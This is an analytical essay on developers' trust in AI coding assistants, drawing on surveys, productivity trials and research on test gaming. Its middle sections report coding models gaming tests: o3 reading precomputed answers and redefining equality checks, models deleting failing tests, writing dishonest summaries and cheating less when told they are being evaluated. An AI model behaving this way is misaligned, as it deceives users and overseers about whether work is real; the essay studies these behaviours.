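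These developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect match). But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

The trial's task times came from the developers' own records, so the trial doesn't show that self-reports are worthless. People can report fairly well how long a task took, but it is much harder for them to say how much longer it would have taken without AI. Stack Overflow's trust question is somewhere between the two in difficulty, because a developer has seen some of her tool's mistakes but has to guess how many she missed.

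METR measured beliefs about speed, not trust in accuracy, so its result doesn't show whether stated trust is too high or too low. The developers had plenty of evidence that the tools were unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify AI-generated code. They still thought AI had saved them time, so developers can evidently doubt a tool's accuracy and still overestimate its usefulness.

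### Where the result stands now

The slowdown describes the tools of early 2025, and even then its size was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
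|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

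The original trial may have had a milder version of this problem. One participant wrote in a LessWrong forum post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Developers could predict to some extent where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates that AI cut task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

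METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has no reliable figure for how much. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as one alternative to timing tasks.

Developers' estimates are much higher than anything in the experiments. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the *value* they produced, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

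METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of its questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Developers are probably right by now that AI makes them faster, but their estimates are still weak evidence of how much.

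In METR's second experiment, developers turned down paid work on tasks they chose themselves rather than do half of it without AI. These refusals may be more informative than the estimates. They show how much developers want the tools, but not that they would accept the output unchecked.

### Following the same people over time

Unlike Stack Overflow, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same people more than once. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, they sent questionnaires to professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both. Most reported spending less time writing code, and over the six months their work shifted modestly towards checking. Vella and Blincoe call the work of directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work". Both questionnaires were only for people currently using AI assistants, so anyone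 who lost trust and stopped using them would be missing from the second.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, measured trust itself. They surveyed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, three times: before a lecture on GitHub Copilot, after the lecture, and after a ten-day project in which the students used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. The students rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5:

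| Statement | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| I know what it will do next, because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |

The table shortens some of the wording and leaves out two statements. Shah and colleagues conclude that trust increased on average, but the changes in overall trust were not statistically significant. The students became much more confident that they understood Copilot but hardly more willing to believe it without proof.

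Trust also changed more for individual students than it did on average. After the project, 39% of students felt that their trust had grown and 37% that it had shrunk. Many of those whose trust had shrunk mentioned incorrect code, or having to do part of the task themselves. A survey like Stack Overflow's, given to this class before and after the project, would have found almost no change, although three quarters of the students had revised their opinion. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of using Copilot from that of the teaching, and students may differ from professionals.

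*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large software company. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, gave Copilot to some engineers for three weeks and asked others to do without it. Among those who received it, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 out of 5, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust did not change significantly. The final groups were small, with 35 engineers using Copilot for the first time and 29 going without, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Still, the engineers clearly came to like the tool without coming to trust it much more. The company's records of code changes and working time also showed no significant effect of Copilot, though three weeks may have been too short for one to appear.

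The first survey in that trial, taken before it began, also bears on the ten-point fall in trust in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. Engineers who had used Copilot were far more likely than the others to find AI tools useful (86% against 44%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust. About 20% of each trusted AI-generated code, and most people were neutral. If the non-users in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey also trusted AI about as much as users did, then trust among users fell by nearly the full ten points. But most of the trial's engineers without experience hadn't got round to trying a new tool, most often citing lack of time. By 2025 the remaining non-users probably included more people who had decided against AI.

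Interviews help explain how someone can trust a tool that often makes mistakes. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 developers at a large technology company in the summer of 2022. The developers spent a week collecting moments when an AI tool had pleased, disappointed or surprised them, then discussed those moments in the interviews. One trusted Copilot even though its code might not run, "because I can always go back and modify it a little bit". Another would consider giving it up if it ever slowed them down. Their trust also varied with the stakes and difficulty of the task. For these developers, trusting a tool meant expecting it to be worth the effort rather than expecting its output to be correct.

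The need for confirmation also depends on how well a developer knows the task. *How Do Developers Interact with AI* (2026) describes a "trust but verify" pattern, in which developers treat suggestions as drafts. They often wanted outside confirmation for tasks they were familiar with but not fluent in.

### How many developers check

The most quoted figures on how often developers check AI-generated code come from Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar reports that 96% of them "don't fully trust" AI-generated code to be functionally correct, and that only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

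Both figures depend on counting only the strongest answer. 4% of respondents completely agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". The 96% is everyone else, including people who somewhat agreed. No other answer drew more than 31%, so at most 35% agreed at all. That is still low, though less dramatic than 4%, and it is compatible with the 32.7% who trusted AI's accuracy in Stack Overflow's survey that year.

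The 48% are also those who completely agreed that they always check. Another 27% seem to have somewhat agreed, which presumably means they usually check. That would leave about a quarter who were neutral or disagreed. In a separate question, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

Even on this reading, distrust doesn't reliably lead to checking. While only 4% of respondents fully trust AI-generated code, 52% did not completely agree that they always check it, so at least 48% neither fully trust it nor firmly claim to check it every time. Some may skip the check only for throwaway scripts. Others may leave it until later, since colleagues and automated tests can still examine committed code before anyone merges it.

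Sonar benefits if companies worry about unchecked code, and its report recommends its own product as the solution. Its post *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) shows that it also recruited some survey respondents from its own user community, who may check their code more carefully than most developers do. People may also exaggerate how often they do what they know they should, so the true share who always check could be below 48%.

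Less experienced developers were more skeptical of AI code in Sonar's survey. Of those with ten years' experience or less, 66% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 48% of those with at least 20 years. In Stack Overflow's survey, by contrast, the most experienced respondents trusted AI slightly less than others did. The senior developers in Sonar's survey may give AI work that suits it better, or be more confident of catching its mistakes, as the company suggests, but they could also be missing some.

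### Logs and recordings

METR's trial offers a partial check on such claims. In it, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings of 44 tasks show that when they worked with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. That could be enough to read a short change in full, but a recording can't show whether the developer understood it. These developers were probably more careful than most, because they worked on projects with strict standards and knew that METR was recording them.

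Records from JetBrains' code editors cover more people over a longer period. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 regular users of the company's AI assistant with 400 people who never used it, from October 2022 to October 2024. Deletions, including undone edits, grew by about 102 a month among AI users and 7.6 among non-users. Part of the difference is because AI users were also typing more. But for every 100 characters of growth in monthly typing, deletions grew by about 17 among AI users and 10 among non-users.

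The researchers also surveyed 62 other developers who used AI. Half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code, and 43.5% thought they did it more. The survey and the logs cover different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone misremembered, but one might expect more developers to notice a change as large as the one in the logs. Deletions are also an imperfect measure of checking, because a developer may delete a suggestion after finding a bug or after changing her mind about the feature.

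Acceptance rates are easier to collect, but Baltes and colleagues object to using them as a measure of trust. In *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, researchers at Google found that developers accepted more suggestions when they were familiar with AI suggestions or expert in the programming language, and fewer when the suggestions were long or appeared in test files. These differences may reflect the effort of checking rather than trust, since an expert can judge a short suggestion at a glance. Developers also don't always keep the code they accept. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers later deleted 18% of the AI-suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

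### Why people use tools they don't trust

Using a tool heavily without trusting its output can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a developer needs an hour to write a function by hand. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on getting a draft and 15 on checking it. If the draft is faulty, repairing it takes another 60 minutes. If she skips the check and the draft is faulty, the fault reaches users and costs 240 minutes to trace and fix. For simplicity, her own code never has faults and her checks catch everything. If a share *q* of drafts is faulty, the average cost in minutes is:

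- 60 by hand
- 20 + 60*q* with AI and a check
- 5 + 240*q* with AI and no check

| Faulty drafts | By hand | AI with a check | AI without a check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 23 | 17 | AI without a check |
| 20% | 60 | 32 | 53 | AI with a check |
| 40% | 60 | 44 | 101 | AI with a check |
| 70% | 60 | 62 | 173 | By hand |

Using AI and checking its output is the most efficient option when between one in twelve and two in three drafts are faulty. The developer should then use the tool for every function and check everything it produces. She could truthfully report in the same survey that she uses the tool daily and distrusts it.

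The result also depends on the stakes and on how easy the code is to check. For a throwaway script, she might lose only 60 minutes to a fault whether she catches it or misses it, so checking never saves time, however inaccurate the tool is. If better tests cut the check on the original function from 15 minutes to 5, using AI with a check would take less time on average than writing by hand, as long as fewer than five in six drafts were faulty. This fits the most common answer in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, that people trust AI's output when they can easily verify it.

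Developers care about effort as well as time. After METR's 2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down on average. Some had found that working with AI took less effort, which may make up for a few extra minutes.

The calculation is less favourable to AI if checks miss some faults. If 40% of drafts are faulty and checks catch three quarters of the faults, the average time per function rises from 44 minutes to 62, slightly more than writing it by hand. But the developer may not notice, because the faults she missed, which could include test gaming, cause trouble only later and perhaps for someone else. Counting only drafting, checking and her own repairs, she would put the time at 38 minutes and conclude that AI saves her 22 minutes per function.

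## Did trust fall when test gaming rose?

Trust may have fallen as test gaming rose, but the evidence for a link is weak. The first publicly reported cases of test gaming in widely used coding models date from early 2025, a few months before the Stack Overflow survey in which trust fell. However, the published rates of test gaming come from researchers' tests and model training, not from developers' everyday work. Stated trust could also have fallen for several other reasons.

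### How training can reward test gaming

AI companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. The tests don't distinguish a real solution from code that merely passes them, like the planted answer in the median example.

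Rewarding test gaming does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model games the tests in 1% of its attempts and passes in 80% of those, while only 5% of its honest attempts pass. Out of 10,000 attempts, 80 pass through test gaming and 495 pass honestly, so test gaming makes up 14% of the rewarded attempts. If the model then gamed the tests in 14% of its next 10,000 attempts, test gaming would make up 72% of the rewarded ones. Real training shifts the mix in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. On an easy task, where 90% of honest attempts pass, test gaming would become slightly rarer because honest attempts would pass more often than gamed ones.

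A model that learned this habit in training can carry it into other work, including work where nobody rewards it for a high score.

### METR's findings on o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (5 June 2025) reports tests of OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks in software development and AI research. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs on the first set, HCAST. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on the second, RE-Bench, occurring in at least 30% of runs. METR suggests that RE-Bench makes hacking easier because the model can see the whole scoring program, but the tasks may also be harder.

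In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to measure its real running time. In another run, o3 redefined the equality check so that any comparison with its output would succeed.

When METR asked o3 whether the first of these plans fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times, so these weren't ordinary errors. On one research task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still hacked in 14 of the 20 runs in which METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

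The 0.7% may be too low. METR found hacking either by investigating unusually high scores or by having another model flag suspicious runs, and then checked the candidates by hand. When it compared the two methods on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found five real cases in total, but both methods found only two of them.

METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models, but hadn't measured the rate across models. A smaller set of experiments, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, also found the most hacking in o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than both the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, so the rate didn't rise with every new model, even in the first half of 2025.

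### Tasks that can't be passed honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted test gaming in *ImpossibleBench* without having to judge each case. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the earlier median example, the description would still ask for the median, but the test would require the answer for 3, 1 and 2 to be 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An honest attempt therefore fails, so any attempt that passes must have broken the instructions.

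Cheating rates varied widely with the kind of task. When the researchers changed one expected value in a test, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of tasks that asked for a single function and 76% of tasks in larger software projects. In a second version, the researchers kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. GPT-5 then cheated on 54% of the tasks in larger projects, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%.

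The prompt also affected how often models cheated. On single functions with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with one of the looser prompts, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the stricter prompt. On the larger projects, letting models hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. METR's instructions not to cheat may have had so little effect on o3 because they didn't offer it an acceptable way to fail.

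We can't tell from these figures how often a developer would encounter test gaming. If 2% of her tasks had a test that contradicted the request, and her assistant gamed half of those tests, she would encounter it in 1% of her tasks. The rate could be higher if models also game tests that are merely hard to pass, or lower if her prompts are strict.

Two developers using the same model could also have quite different experiences. One might let the assistant edit the tests and ask it to make them all pass, while the other keeps the tests read-only and asks it to report anything odd. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests stopped models from altering them but not from writing special cases to pass them. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, so the second developer would probably see much less cheating from Claude than the first would.

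### Anthropic's models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. In February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company began reporting how it detects reward hacking, according to *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026), which covers its cards up to April 2026. At first it used an automatic classifier. Since then it has generally had its best current model monitor the training of the next one. Better monitors catch more, so a change in the number of cases found during training could come from the monitor rather than the model being trained.

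Separate tests with impossible coding problems avoid some of that difficulty. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of these problems, or 20.0% when prompted not to hack. All earlier models did worse. The summary also says Anthropic observed failing tests being deleted instead of fixed.

Whether a developer discovers such faults depends partly on how the model describes its work. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic asked its models to summarise coding sessions in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Mythos 5 and 4.6% for Fable 5. Dishonest summaries can hide test gaming, although they are a separate problem.

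The newest models seem to cheat less in tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks contain tempting shortcuts. In that benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

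But in one of the environments where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same sentence only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate in a recognisable test may understate how often a model cheats in everyday use.

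METR warned in 2025 that training models against a monitor could teach them to hack in ways the monitor misses. It argued that researchers would need to look more carefully for subtle cases if blatant ones disappeared. Consistent with this concern, peralice observed that some runs by Fable 5.2 looked honest at first because the model had misreported the numbers its code used.

### One model at two points in its training

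Most of these results compare finished models, which differ in many ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead compares versions of one model, o3, saved at different points in a single training run. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the program that scores its work.

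They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
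|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later in training, the model's behaviour depended far more on what it expected the grader to favour. Across 14 other coding evaluations, which used harmless choices such as quotation mark style, its average preference for the option it expected the grader to favour also rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

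This is better evidence of an increase than METR's impression of o3, because it compares versions of the same model from a single training run. But Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency to follow the grader, not how often the model games tests. They also used intermediate versions from a run without safety training, while developers worked with the finished o3. The study supports the idea that reinforcement learning can encourage this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show how often it occurred in the tools in use in 2025.

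### Why the rates don't form a trend

It would be convenient to plot test gaming year by year next to stated trust. The published rates don't allow it, because they depend so much on the test:

| Test | Model | Runs or tasks with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST software tasks | o3 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench research tasks | o3 | 30% or more |
| ImpossibleBench, single functions, one changed value | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
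| ImpossibleBench, larger projects, one changed value | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Anthropic's impossible problems, no warning | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Anthropic's impossible problems, warning in the prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | 20.0% |
| Tasks with tempting shortcuts | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% |
| Tasks with tempting shortcuts | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% |

Comparing rows from different tests can give opposite trends. The first and fourth rows would suggest that test gaming rose a hundredfold in 2025, and the second and last that it fell by two thirds between 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within one test are safer, and they suggest that the newest Anthropic models cheat less than their predecessors.

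None of the rows describes ordinary users' sessions. The evidence about those sessions comes from individual stories. For example, Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests were failing. Such stories show that test gaming reached real projects, but not how often.

There is also no measured rate of test gaming for the tools developers used in 2023 and 2024. Earlier models may have gamed tests less, or researchers may have looked for it less. Only a few documented cases, METR's impression and the plausible effect of reinforcement learning support the claim that test gaming rose in the years when stated trust supposedly went from stable to falling.

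### The dates side by side

| Date | Test gaming | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Stack Overflow: 42% trust AI's accuracy |
| 2024 | | Stack Overflow: 43%. DORA: 39% have little or no trust |
| February 2025 | Anthropic reports on detecting reward hacking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| April 2025 | METR publishes evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini | |
| 29 May to 23 June 2025 | METR's report on reward hacking (5 June) | Stack Overflow: 33% |
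| 13 June to 21 July 2025 | | DORA: 30% have little or no trust |
| October 2025 | ImpossibleBench | |
| April 2026 | Card for Claude Mythos Preview | |
| June 2026 | Card for Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | |
| 23 June to early August 2026 | Study of o3's training run (July) | Stack Overflow: new trust question |

The April dates come from METR's archive. Antipov says the 2026 survey closed on 5 August, but Stack Overflow says it ran "over seven weeks", which would put the end nearly a week later. The difference doesn't matter here.

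Stack Overflow therefore has two survey waves from before the reported cases and two from after them, but it changed the trust question for the last one, so only one of the later waves is comparable with the earlier ones. A single fall in trust could have many explanations, such as the arrival of reluctant new users.

### What speaks for a link

Trust held steady in 2024, before anyone reported test gaming in these tools, and fell in the first survey wave after the reports. This timing fits the explanation that test gaming reduced trust, whereas a fall in 2024 would have counted against it.

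Developers who encountered test gaming would also often have noticed it, at least if they looked. METR found the hacking it saw in 2025 fairly blatant. Code that didn't work usually failed in ways that someone could see by glancing at it or trying the program, and the text o3 generated openly described what it was doing.

The main complaint in the 2025 survey was about solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". That could include some test gaming, but most ordinary bugs fit the description too.

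Finally, most of the rise in distrust came from the answer "highly distrust". A developer who catches her assistant faking a result might well choose the strongest answer, while a few more bugs might only make her a little warier. But the 2025 figures also began counting non-users, which would produce the same pattern.

### How large the effect would have to be

Agents are the tools most likely to game tests, because they can run the tests and edit the files when they fail. In 2025 only 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents at work. If test gaming lowered trust only among these users, their trust would have had to fall by about 33 points to lower the overall figure by ten points. If their trust had started at the overall average of 43%, only about 10% of them would still have trusted AI.

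That is very hard to believe, given that 49% of daily AI users trusted it that year. If all the agent users were daily AI users, that would be impossible, because even if every other daily user trusted it, the share among all daily users would be only about 41%.

Waters reports in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* that 14.1% of developers used agents every day. These developers had the most opportunities to encounter test gaming, but even if all of them had gone from average trust to none, overall trust would have dropped by only six percentage points.

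Among AI users alone, trust may have fallen by only 1 to 5 points, and a fall that small is easier to explain this way. Agent users were about two fifths of AI users, so a fall of roughly 3 to 13 points among them would be enough to produce it. Test gaming could have contributed, as could ordinary errors, rising expectations or reluctant newcomers.

We can also estimate how often a developer would encounter each kind of fault. Suppose she gave o3 five tasks a day between its evaluation in mid-April 2025 and the opening of the survey, or about 150 tasks. At METR's lower rate of 0.7%, she would have encountered about one case of reward hacking. If one output in five had an ordinary error, she would have encountered 30 of those. For test gaming to be the main reason she lost trust, that one case would have to matter more than the 30 ordinary errors. It might, if it made her doubt every passing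 test. At RE-Bench's rate she would have encountered 45 cases, but few developers work mainly on tasks where the model can read its own scoring program.

Test gaming could also have lowered trust among developers who never encountered it. Cheng and colleagues found that developers judge AI tools partly by other people's experiences online, and complaints about deleted tests are memorable. The effect would then not be limited to developers who use agents. But DORA's respondents should have seen such stories too, and the share of them with little or no trust fell. This is evidence against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because DORA asked a broader question that may have hidden a loss of trust in code.

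### Trust in which model?

Comparing models would be a better test than comparing years. If test gaming lowers trust, developers who mainly use models that often game tests should trust AI less than those who use models that rarely do. Rates of test gaming differ widely between models. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, for example, GPT-4.1 cheated far less often than GPT-5 or o3 on the larger projects.

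The published survey results don't break trust down by model. Stack Overflow asked in 2025 which models people had used, and 81.4% named OpenAI's GPT models, according to Waters. Since Stack Overflow publishes individual answers, someone could compare trust among users of different models. The comparison would be rough, because most respondents probably used several models and the "GPT" label covers models with very different rates of test gaming.

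One available result by model doesn't favour a link between test gaming and lower trust. Claude Sonnet was the most admired AI model in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey: 67.5% of people who had used it wanted to keep using it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the first widely used models with reported reward hacking. Admiration is not the same as trust, and the survey's label covers several versions of Sonnet, some of which reward hacked less. Still, if test gaming had badly damaged developers' opinion of the tools, Sonnet is one of the models where the damage should have shown.

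By 2026, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot were the most common agents, used by 66% and 59% of agent users in Stack Overflow's survey. But the agent alone doesn't identify the model, since Copilot lets people choose between models from several companies.

### Did trust recover as models cheated less?

Newer models game tests less, and Stack Overflow announced that 87% of respondents to its 2026 survey had some trust in AI's output. This could suggest that trust rises as test gaming declines.

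The surveys don't show whether trust fell when test gaming rose, because the 87% trust figure comes from new answer options that count conditional trust as trust. Also, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is dated two weeks before the survey opened, so most respondents' experience came from older models.

A lower rate of test gaming per task doesn't necessarily mean developers encounter it less often, either. The share of developers using agents at work almost doubled between the 2025 survey and April 2026. If each user gave agents the same number of tasks as before, a model that cheated half as often would produce about as many cases across all developers. Agents also now do more of the work, so the number of cases could have grown.

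### Measuring exposure and trust in the same people

None of the surveys and experiments described so far recorded both how often individual developers encountered test gaming and how much they trusted the tool. Shah and colleagues come closest, since many of the students whose trust shrank mentioned incorrect code, but the researchers didn't separate test gaming from ordinary errors.

A study could do this by following the same developers for some months, with permission to examine their agents' sessions. Researchers would look for altered tests and special cases, including those the developers missed, and regularly ask the developers about trust. The study could be short. If agents gamed tests in 0.7% of tasks and each developer ran five tasks a day, about half of the developers would encounter at least one case within a month, and the other half would provide a comparison.

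Asking developers whether they had seen test gaming would be cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret. A developer who already distrusts her assistant reads its code more closely and so finds more hard-coded test answers. Distrust would then correlate with reports of test gaming even if test gaming had no effect on trust. Following developers over time helps because it shows whether the distrust or the reports came first. Randomly assigning developers to models with different rates of test gaming would help more, provided the models were otherwise about equally capable.

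## What can the surveys not tell apart?

The surveys can't distinguish between the causes of a bad result or the reasons for low trust, because developers with very different experiences give the same answer. They also capture only the failures that developers notice, so a model that games tests could earn more trust than one that fails less often.

### Four routes to almost-right code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to split a long product list into pages, and the result is almost right. At least four things could have gone wrong:

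| Cause | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The last page leaves out the final product |
| Missing context | The pages work, but the mobile app needed the full list and now breaks |
| Vague request | More products load as the user scrolls, but the developer wanted page numbers |
| Test gaming | The right products appear for the list in the test and for no other list |

She could tick Stack Overflow's "almost right" item in all four cases, although each needs a different fix. Better documentation might have prevented the broken app, and a clearer request would have produced page numbers.

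The mix-up over scrolling is a real example from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They examined records of 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. A language model labelled the causes, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. An episode could have more than one cause:

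| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| Vague or incomplete request | 15.4% |
| Acting before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.5% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 4.3% |
| Applying a default against the developer's wishes | 2.4% |
| Impossible to determine | 26.9% |

For episodes involving faulty code, the share with no identifiable cause rises to 49.5%. A developer knows her project better than someone reading a transcript, so she could probably explain more of these cases. But she would have to investigate, and she has little reason to if she only wants the list fixed.

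The list of causes doesn't include test gaming. Some cases of gaming may be among the 22.6% of episodes in which an agent misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. But an agent can also misreport its work after an honest attempt.

Developers may disagree about whether a misunderstanding is the tool's fault. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) quotes Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, calling English "a lousy language" for anything that has to be unambiguous. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, so they often guess what a vague request means. When the guess is wrong, one developer will blame the agent, while another will blame her own request and leave the box unticked.

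### Why trust might fall

Lower trust could reflect worse output, but the evidence on quality is mixed. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that programs written with agents failed less often than the standard human-written versions. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as human-written code. Both studies compare AI with people, but worse output would explain a fall in trust only if AI's output had become worse over time, or seemed to have.

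Tang and colleagues found that the number of objections developers made to agents' work, per message, fell between February 2025 and April 2026. That suggests the agents' work improved, but the researchers could count only the problems that developers raised in the conversation. Objections would also have fallen if developers had begun to check the work less.

Trust could also fall while a tool improves, if developers give it harder work. Here is an invented example:

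| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 60% |
| Failures on easy tasks | 5% | 4% |
| Failures on hard tasks | 40% | 30% |
| Failures overall | 12% | 20% |

The tool improved at both kinds of task, but its user now sees it fail on one task in five instead of one in eight. Developers seem to be handing over more work. In the SWE-chat data, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. This doesn't show that the tasks became harder, though it would be surprising if they had stayed the same.

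Trust also depends on what developers expect. One developer interviewed by Cheng and colleagues had read online that the assistant Tabnine wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in a file. The developer found that it mostly completed single lines, was disappointed, and stopped using it. Another had watched a video of a different assistant, Kite, that included its failures, and expected less from the start. If advertising and news coverage raise expectations faster than the tools improve, trust can fall even when the number of mistakes stays the same.

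Stack Overflow suggests in an essay that constant change makes the tools hard to trust, and compares them to a kitchen knife that keeps changing shape. A developer who has learned where her assistant fails has to learn again after each update, even if the new version is better. Across the whole 2025 survey, use rose and trust fell, but daily users trusted AI more than weekly users did. The overall trends don't show that "the more developers used AI, the less they trusted it", as Stack Overflow concludes in the essay.

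### Employers, jobs and privacy

Other reasons for low trust have little to do with the output. In a survey of 1,000 developers by the consultancy Adaptavist, 52% used AI more often than necessary because their organisation expected it (Sugue, 2026, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*). In the same survey, 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% worried they could lose their job if they didn't use it.

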